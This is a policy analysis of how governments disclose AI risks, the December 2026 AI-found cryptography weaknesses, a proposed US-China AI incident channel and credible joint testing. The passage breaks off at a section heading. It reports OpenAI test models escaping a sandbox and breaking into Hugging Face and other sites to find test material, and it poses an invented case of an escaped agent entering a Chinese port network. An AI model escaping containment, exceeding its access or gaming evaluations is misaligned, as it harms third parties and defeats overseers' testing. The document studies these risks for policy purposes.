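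| The two sides measure differently | They see the same data and reach different conclusions | An agreed test method that both sides can repeat |
| A safety proposal comes with demands for commercial or military advantage | The reply concerns motives and leaves the evidence alone | Separate negotiations, and terms that cost the proposer something too |
| An earlier bargain had no clear terms | Each side accuses the other of breaking it | Written obligations and an agreed way to settle complaints |
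| Officials fear blame for responding | Messages go unanswered, though the government has no stated objection | Authority in advance to confirm facts and reply |

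## Deciding which AI risks to disclose, and to whom

A government that wants others to believe its warnings about AI has to decide how much evidence to show them. It can describe a model's capabilities, such as finding flaws in software. It can describe the safeguards against misuse and unwanted behaviour, and the known failures of those safeguards. It can also report residual risk, the danger its experts think remains after all precautions.

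The drawbacks of disclosure depend on what is disclosed. If a rival's researchers learn that a model can do something, they know it is possible, which may be enough to make them try harder. A detailed account of a safeguard helps attackers get around it. Known failures are embarrassing for the developer to disclose, but they are often the most useful information for anyone who runs a similar model. An estimate of residual risk reveals almost nothing sensitive, but it is hard to believe because the people who make it have a stake in the result.

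Whom to tell depends on who can act on the danger. If millions of organisations have to update their systems, only a public announcement will reach them, but attackers will read it too. An ally can receive more detail in confidence. A rival needs to know about cross-border dangers and the available defences, but seldom how an attack works. An international body can reach states that have no AI laboratories and few intelligence partners, though a secret shared with all its members will probably leak soon.

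Computer security researchers use a routine called coordinated disclosure to decide when to publish a flaw. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed period for a repair (often 90 days) and then publishes. The routine works because one company can fix the flaw. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, and some AI findings concern mathematics that the whole internet uses. In such cases the discoverer has to choose which governments and companies to tell first. An incident that is still spreading leaves no time for these choices and needs a separate warning channel.

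### What the law already makes public

Legislators wrote the existing disclosure laws mainly to protect their own residents. Foreign governments can read whatever becomes public as a result.

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, which describes how they manage risk in general, and a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law in the company's own country requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and the company may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office can demand more information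 and test models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model above that computing threshold, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send assessments of models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these remain confidential. No official has to approve any of these documents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell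 below the computing threshold, so the law may not have required risk summaries for them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows the Californian law closely, but it also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

China's main rule, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, requires a company to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not the assessments. The national standard for these assessments focuses mostly on the content of a model's answers, such as political or discriminatory material, and much less on whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A foreign government can learn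 more by downloading China's open-weight models than by reading the register.

| Rule | What a foreign government can read | What stays confidential | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of training data and, for some models, summaries of the framework and risk report | The full framework and model report | The AI Office, which can also run its own tests |
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework and a risk summary for each new model above the threshold | Redacted passages and assessments of internal use | The attorney general, after a suspected violation |
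| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California, plus the new office's annual reports | Redacted passages and confidential filings | The new office and the attorney general |
| China's Interim Measures | The names of registered services | The security assessment | The Cyberspace Administration |

These laws reveal little about models that companies have built but not released. The European report is due only when a model goes on the market, and the Californian filings on internal use are confidential. A rival worried about what a laboratory will be able to do next year can therefore learn little from either.

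### What redaction leaves for an outside reader

Some companies publish more than the law requires. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would carry out sabotage on its own initiative. The company judged that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of such sabotage contributing substantially to a catastrophe. METR, which read a fuller version than the public one, agreed with the conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning.

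The public version gives the conclusion and the main steps of the argument. Anthropic argued that the model lacked consistent harmful goals, that it was not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage without getting caught, and that the company's monitoring and security reduced the danger further. Anyone with access to the released model can look for evidence against the claims about its goals and abilities. The claims about monitoring concern Anthropic's internal systems, so a foreign official has to take Anthropic's or METR's word for them.

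The redactions in METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's pace of development are a bigger problem for outsiders because they cannot tell whether the missing data would support a different estimate.

Redactions do less harm if the reader knows what they cover. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years, and to describe and justify what they removed as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects. An international arrangement could also require companies to name the outsiders who have read the redacted passages. Those outsiders could then state whether the passages change the conclusion, though this would help only readers who trust them.

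### Safety knowledge that rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined how much a state exposes itself by working with a rival on AI safety. They considered four dangers: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, leak sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. They judged research on verification and shared protocols most suitable for cooperation. They were more cautious about evaluations, because tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve information that matters to national security.

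The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is more optimistic. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors can share with little risk to themselves, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Its examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, standards for risk management, some verification mechanisms and some risk evaluations. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The document is a research agenda and does not bind any government.

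The two positions are easier to reconcile if a government treats a test's results separately from its contents. Sharing a result such as "this model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon" warns a rival without teaching it much, but the test questions may show which steps specialists find difficult. Similarly, a hard hacking exercise with automatic scoring is a good way to measure a model, but a developer can also use it to train one through reinforcement learning. Elicitation methods are also risky to share because they can bring out useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

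Research on making AI models behave well can also make them more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model, grew partly out of safety research and later became a central technique behind commercial chatbots. This weakens a popular comparison with the Cold War, when, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes, Washington cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those devices did not make Soviet warheads more powerful, but a technique that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon.

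Rivals can share some knowledge about AI risks without helping each other build stronger models. They can tell each other that a particular safeguard fails, agree on what a risk report should contain, or compare the thresholds at which they would hold back a model. They can also work on hardware that lets a state prove it is keeping a commitment without showing its models.

American and Chinese officials could start from that material in different ways. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Knight and Singer (2026) favour working with Beijing on research priorities and coordinated testing while the two countries continue to compete. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest and pragmatic. Parallel work exposes fewer secrets because each government deals mainly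 with its own AI, but it also makes it harder for each to tell whether the other has done what it said.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use, and the company described both publicly.

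Later findings were more dangerous. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, but they leave the American standards for post-quantum cryptography untouched, because those standards rely on different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the threat was not immediate, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

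*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the private discussions had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request for only tightly defined teams to continue, in close coordination with the NSA.

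VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied with the pause. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that their joint statement appeared to confirm that testing continues. The companies did not mention a pause in the statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

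In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports responsible disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She wants discoverers to be careful about what they publish, but sees no reason to make fewer discoveries. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser acknowledges in the essay that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

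The facts of the case mostly support her. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too. If the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind, a Chinese laboratory might repeat the work during 2027. But nobody outside the companies knows how much the discoveries depended on unreleased models or on the researchers' skill. A pause has a clear benefit because China cannot steal results that do not exist yet, but it also leaves defenders less sure how quickly they have to act.

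Secrecy also made the public warning harder to understand. The blogger thezvi describes the sequence of events in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells", and speculation spread. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards. The US government issued its warning two days later, and many readers connected it to the papers. Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) reported that the warning came after Anthropic announced a new method. The companies stated clearly on 5 December that the secret findings were unrelated to those papers.

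Outsiders could still learn something from what the companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Speeding up the switch is expensive, so it is better evidence of a real problem than the wording of the statement. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common cryptographic standard. Such a step protects users but also gives attackers a hint about where to look.

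Proving a discovery to a sceptical government is a separate problem. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone can check a complete attack that runs in a few hours by using the code to recover a secret key. An attack that only speeds up codebreaking is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the discoverer's claim. Sending a rival the code or proof would also give it the attack. If the attack is complete, the rival could instead create a test key and ask the discoverer to break it. The December findings could not be tested this way at full strength, because the companies had not broken encryption.

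### What it means to hear second

European officials had to assess the danger and reassure the public with little reliable information, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), an Azerbaijani news report citing Politico. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected the most important facts to reach Europe late. The report compares the episode to spring 2026, when Anthropic announced how good Mythos was at finding software flaws and Europe also had to interpret partial information from the US.

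European governments cannot properly judge the gap between their own timetables and the two companies' 2027 target without knowing what the companies found. The EU plans to protect critical infrastructure with post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and the Commission announced no change, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. Germany's cybersecurity agency thought further advances might force organisations to move much faster. Britain kept its targets of January 2031 for priority systems and 2035 for everything else. The companies' earlier target does not prove that the European dates are too late, because switching a whole country to new cryptography is a far larger job than switching two companies.

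Britain may have learned more than most allies. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery. His confirmation gives other allies some further evidence, but it is unclear from the reports whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on American colleagues.

China had no such source. Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* argued that if only a few foreign models can find and fix flaws, other people effectively decide when a country can defend itself. It called for strong Chinese models that can do this work. The article drew on remarks at an event held by MiniMax, which sells such models, but a government could dislike depending on a rival's warnings even without a commercial motive.

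Telling the NSA first makes this worse, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A Chinese official can reasonably wonder whether the NSA used the months between the private reports and the public warning to read other countries' messages. The public warning is more reassuring. The NSA gave up some potential advantage by helping to issue it, because anyone who follows it, including the Chinese military, becomes harder to spy on.

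China's government also learns of some flaws first, because its 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities require companies to report flaws in their products to it within two days. The rules also bar people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A reciprocal arrangement would have to address both countries' practices. A modest version would require a government that learns of a weakness in widely used cryptography to tell the others, by a fixed deadline, which systems to replace and with what, though it could keep the method secret.

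### How disclosure fails

Selective reporting is the hardest failure to detect, because every published statement may be true. One sign is a test that appears in one risk report and is missing from the next. Another is a list of successes without the number of attempts. Agreeing on a fixed list of tests before anyone knows the results leaves less room for selective reporting.

A developer can also publish a hash of a confidential report, which is a short digital fingerprint of the text. An agreed reader can later confirm that the developer has not rewritten the report by checking that it still produces the same hash. The developer needs to add some random text to the report before hashing it. Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice research, posted a hash of a paper's title without adding any on 29 November, and the title was public by the next morning. A matching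 hash proves that a report has not changed, but the report may have been incomplete from the start.

Disclosure can also look like boasting. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest features at first. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share offerings that might break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Limiting access reduces sales, which makes the warning more credible, though exclusivity can attract customers. Readers have more reason to be suspicious when a company describes the danger in detail and the safeguards in a few lines.

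A rival can see the disclosure of an AI risk as a threat. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The discloser can recognise this failure when the other government responds by talking about the discloser's power and intentions and calling for an equivalent of its own. A disclosure is less likely to be seen as a threat if it includes a defence that the recipient can use immediately.

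Penalising companies for disclosing risks discourages them from doing so again. The AI companies told the government about their progress in cryptography, and it asked them to stop the work. VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models. Officials may have had good reasons, but companies treated this way learn that they can lose a product by reporting bad news. Over time, their reports may become shorter and vaguer, their results may cluster just below the level that triggers action, and outsiders may hear of failures mainly through leaks.

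In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Governments could similarly agree not to impose sanctions over a safety failure that another state reports promptly, while keeping the right to impose them if the state hides the failure.

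## Setting up a warning channel for AI incidents

An incident notification is a prompt, factual message from one government to another about a serious AI event. It must be useful to the receiving government, which may have only hours to act while much is still uncertain. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings, but by early December they had not publicly explained how it would work.

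### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, two years after the first official US-China AI talks in Geneva. He and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said that the two sides would soon start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In July, Chow noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the governments had announced few details.

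On 20 September Bessent proposed a channel for incident warnings. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials that weekend. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

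The two announcements differ slightly. The next exchange is "in November 2026" in the Chinese version, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and "by November 2026" in the White House version, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. A written procedure could avoid confusion by describing the events that require a warning and using neither term.

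In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent confirmed the plan for a direct channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported that China, in its account of the meeting, called on both countries to keep AI under human control, while Bessent described an understanding on military decisions.

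It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 24 November an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. By early December no public report had confirmed that it happened. By contrast, when the two countries' new working group on agriculture met on 23 and 24 November, China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Officials may have held the AI talks quietly or postponed them, perhaps until closer to the December G20 summit in Miami, where The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again. Until one of the governments confirms that the channel is open, no one can count on it in an emergency.

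The channel's main terms are also missing from public statements. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in them about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

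### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep models away from outside systems. The models found a flaw in the sandbox, got out and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's tests, according to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*.

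Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from other companies, but the safeguards on those models blocked the material because they could not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then successfully used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, the week after it happened, and investigated it with Hugging Face.

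Sherman mainly concludes that the United States would weaken its own defences if it banned Chinese models outright. The incident also shows that a similar event would be hard to interpret if it crossed a border. An intruder searching an AI company's files for test material looks like an industrial spy, and few investigators would guess that a model was trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare records because they were in the same country and had no reason to suspect each other's government. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would probably have gone to the Chinese authorities, who would have seen an attack from a company that works with the NSA.

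OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents also hacked into other websites, including a data portal of the Australian government, a US ally, The Straits Times reported. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

### The record of earlier hotlines

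The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and prayed that he would go straight to the telegraph office (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The hotline carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate them and think, and operators tested it every hour. Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two countries did not agree until 1971 on which nuclear accidents they would report to each other immediately.

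The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, do more routine work. Their staff work around the clock and exchange standard notices about matters such as missile launches. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would continue to give warning of ballistic missile launches under a separate agreement. Since 2013 the two countries have also been able to use the centres for messages about cyber incidents, which is probably the closest precedent for an AI channel.

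The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. Calls on their hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, also describes problems with the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries have had since 2008. A call requires 48 hours' notice, and China left the link dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the balloon incident of 2023.

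The link did help in 2020, according to Ruhl. American officials had learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the link to tell his counterpart that none was coming. China was anxious for information then and did not have to explain anything, whereas in the failures it was either angry at the United States or embarrassed by its own conduct. This is a small sample, and because most crisis communication is secret, some successes may be unknown outside government. But if an American AI agent damaged something in China, Beijing would be angry, and the call might fail as those in 1999 and 2001 did.

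### What counts as an incident

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published their provisional proposal soon after the Beijing summit. They want a channel between the United States and China only, housed in civilian agencies and narrow in scope. Its use would be voluntary, and messages would contain technical facts about an incident, with no accusations or intelligence.

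They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. It would probably also exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which two companies handled by themselves. If only emergencies on that scale qualify, the channel's operators may go years without sending a real message.

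The proposal also excludes clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state, leaving them to other channels. This makes sense once investigators know who was responsible, but they seldom know in the first hours. A duty officer needs a rule based on facts available by then. For example, the rule could require a warning whenever an AI agent has entered systems outside its operator's control without permission, some of those systems are in the other country, and the operator cannot confirm that the agent has stopped. The officer could then send the warning without knowing whether the cause was an accident, a theft or a flaw in the model.

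The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defines incidents more broadly, as events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights. It calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm "hazards". Its 2025 common reporting framework lists 29 kinds of information about an incident, and Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two governments draw on it for a shared template. The framework is better suited to comparing incidents later than to emergencies, because nobody can provide all 29 kinds of information in the first hour. China is not an OECD member and had no vote on the framework, so its officials may prefer a jointly written form that borrows the useful parts.

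IAPS proposes three tiers of use but does not define them in the post. It does refer to the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, draws between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. The two governments could use tiers like these:

| Tier | Example | First message | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine exchange | A test message, or lessons from an incident that is over | On a fixed date | Confirmation of receipt |
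| Precautionary notice | An agent has left its test environment and may be able to reach foreign systems | Within a day | Confirmation within an hour |
| Urgent alert | An agent has entered systems in the other country, or thieves have copied a dangerous model | Within two hours of the government finding out | Confirmation within 30 minutes and an answer within six hours |

### Who sits at each end

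Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel, with technical support from CAISI. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. They suggest that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration run the Chinese end together. The foreign ministry has the diplomatic contacts but lacks the technical knowledge, so the Cyberspace Administration might take the lead.

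Civilian hosts may protect the channel from military disputes, but they do not command the forces that might retaliate. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, would include military, industry and cybersecurity representatives in subgroups and use existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. At a minimum, civilian duty officers need a way to reach military command immediately.

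Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks on AI, and officials prepared the next round as part of the trade consultations, United Daily News reported. Both men have direct access to their leaders, which helps get an agreement signed. But the same officials also negotiate over chips, tariffs and rare earths, so either side could be tempted to hold up the warning channel to gain something in another dispute. The leaders could use the trade talks to set up the channel and then hand its daily operation to technical agencies.

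### Deadlines and the problem at home

A government cannot warn another about an incident that its own companies have not reported. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An AI agent's escape may not qualify if it hurts nobody. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had to report significant cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese government could learn of the intrusion days before the US government learned which company had caused it.

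In early December several leading American companies agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and introduce controls against models unexpectedly gaining access to other systems, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The first deadlines are on 31 December. These steps should make such incidents rarer, but a warning channel also needs companies to report them to the government quickly. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. The American and Chinese governments could each introduce such a rule without negotiating with the other.

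Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start setting up the channel without waiting for it to improve, because the setup will also take time. That seems right, provided neither side treats silence as proof that nothing has happened. A deadline in a voluntary channel can only be a target, but it is still useful because an officer who sends an incomplete message on time can cite it if a superior complains.

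### Messages and confirmation

A first message should contain what the receiver needs to protect itself, such as the time the incident began, the network addresses involved and any step that will stop the damage. It should leave out the model's design and how it broke in. If the agent used an unknown software flaw, the sender can tell the software's maker privately and advise the receiver to disconnect the affected product. A skilled receiver may still work out the flaw from this advice, but withholding the advice would let the damage continue.

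The receiver should confirm receipt at once, and the rules should state that confirming a message does not mean accepting its contents. An officer can then reply without admitting anything or waiting for a political decision.

Both sides also need to know that a message is real. A forged warning could make a government shut down a port or power station needlessly. The original Moscow hotline used one-time tapes, which held random keys that each side delivered through its embassy and used only once. This method has become attractive again because it does not depend on the mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses.

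### The first 24 hours of an invented case

Suppose an American company is testing an agent and it escapes, as OpenAI's models did. At 04:10 UTC, while searching for more computing power, it enters the network of a company that runs a port in eastern China. The port's staff detect an intruder near the system that schedules the cranes and shut that system down, so ships start to queue.

| Hours after entry | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows |
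|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet. The developer has noticed strange connections and is trying to stop the agent | The port has reported an intruder using rented American servers. Nobody there suspects an AI agent |
| 6 | CAISI has the developer's account and a partial list of addresses. Officials are still asking whether a US agency was active in the same network | The intruder worked faster than a human team could. Investigators cannot tell whether it wanted to damage the port |
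| 24 | The developer has reconstructed most of what the agent did but cannot rule out a surviving copy | Investigators have their own record of the intrusion and can compare it with American messages. Senior leaders have probably formed a view |

By hour 6, Beijing has evidence that could easily suggest an attack, so Washington should not wait until it has a full explanation. If the developer called CAISI during the third hour, a first message at 07:10 UTC might read:

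> At 04:10 UTC today an AI agent that a US company was testing entered outside computer systems without permission. Some of these systems appear to be in China. A list of addresses follows. The company shut down all the agent's known processes at 06:40 UTC, and you should see no activity from the listed addresses after that time. If you do, please tell us immediately. We do not know whether the agent copied or changed anything. We have no indication that a US government body directed the agent, and we are checking. The company is preserving its records. Please confirm receipt. We will write again by 10:00 UTC.

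American officials would be under pressure to replace the sentence about checking with a flat denial. In 1960 Washington described a U-2 spy plane lost over the Soviet Union as a weather research aircraft, and then Khrushchev revealed he had captured the pilot. If American officials denied involvement and later discovered that an intelligence agency had been in the port's network for its own reasons, Beijing would have little reason to believe the rest of the message.

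Beijing might not believe an honest message either. A government caught in a covert operation would also want to blame a runaway AI, so the explanation alone is weak evidence. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States said it had hit the building by mistake because of outdated maps, and many Chinese officials never accepted this. Chinese officials might also suspect that American questions about the damage were meant to find out how well the port's defences worked.

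The statement that activity stopped at 06:40 is more persuasive because Chinese investigators can check it against their own records. A covert operator could also stop on time, but it would have to give up its access and hand over a list of its own servers. Such an operator might have a second way in, so the message should reduce Beijing's suspicion but not remove it. Later messages could add the agent's activity logs for the port, which Chinese investigators could compare with their own line by line.

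China could also use the channel first, by asking Washington at hour 2 whether it recognised the addresses. If Washington were really attacking, it would learn from the question that China had found the intruder, so Chinese security officials might prefer to stay quiet and watch. The rules should allow such questions, but neither government can count on receiving them.

### Whether the two governments would use it

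A warning channel needs less trust than most arrangements between rivals. The Soviet Union and the United States opened their hotline within a year of nearly going to war. A government benefits from a warning even if it distrusts the sender, because it can check the addresses listed in the warning and disconnect a threatened system before deciding who was responsible. The channel also fits Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao's advice to start with subjects less sensitive than nuclear weapons.

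Elmgren and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel roughly the same need for warnings. There is some evidence that they do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". But a shared fear of accidents does not make officials willing to talk during a political crisis, and the unanswered calls show that this is when channels have been weakest.

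Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers regularly discuss safety at sea and in the air. Its latest meeting took place in Shanghai in the same week that the new American chip rule took effect, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The talks went ahead despite that dispute, but China cancelled meetings under the same agreement during the Taiwan crisis of 2022. A written rule could forbid either side from suspending an AI channel for political reasons, but a government willing to suspend the channel could also break the rule.

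The way Americans describe the benefits could also discourage Beijing. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in China, told an audience in July that talks give Washington a view of Chinese successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and spoke of exploiting those vulnerabilities. Her remarks were about AI dialogue in general, but they match the Chinese military's fear of transparency. A channel that carries only incident messages gives each side less to exploit than broader talks do.

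Using the channel often for minor matters is probably the best preparation for a crisis. Officers who exchange a message every week know the form and each other's names, and each honest report of a small, embarrassing incident makes the next report easier to believe. The two governments could also hold unannounced drills at night and on public holidays, and publish how long each side took to confirm receipt. Until they have done that a few times, outsiders should assume the first urgent alert may go unanswered.

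## Designing a test that a rival can believe

A warning channel helps only after something has gone wrong. A test can reveal a dangerous ability before a company releases a model, but a rival will discount the result if the side that ran the test could have rigged it. A dishonest tester has some chance to do this at nearly every step, so the two governments need to agree on the whole procedure before anyone sees a score.

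Suppose Washington and Beijing want to know whether a new model could break into an electricity company's control network without human help.

### The risk and the decision

The two sides should first agree on how they will use the test result. If they will use it to decide whether a company may release the model, they need to set a threshold early, such as success on half the tasks, so that neither side can change it later. If defenders will use it only to decide how quickly to update their systems, getting a rough estimate early may be more useful than waiting for a precise one.

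A narrow question is easier to agree on than a broad one such as whether the model is safe. According to *Can we test for trust?* (2025), Digital Watch's report on a panel discussion, METR's policy director Chris Painter said that current tests detect the arrival of dangerous capabilities but do not prove that a system is safe. A reassuring result therefore supports only a limited claim, for example that skilled testers with a certain budget could not get the model to break into a certain kind of network.

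Hacking is a convenient subject for a first joint test because testers can build an invented network and a computer can check whether the AI agent got in. A test on biological weapons matters at least as much, but its questions may be secret.

### The model and the tasks

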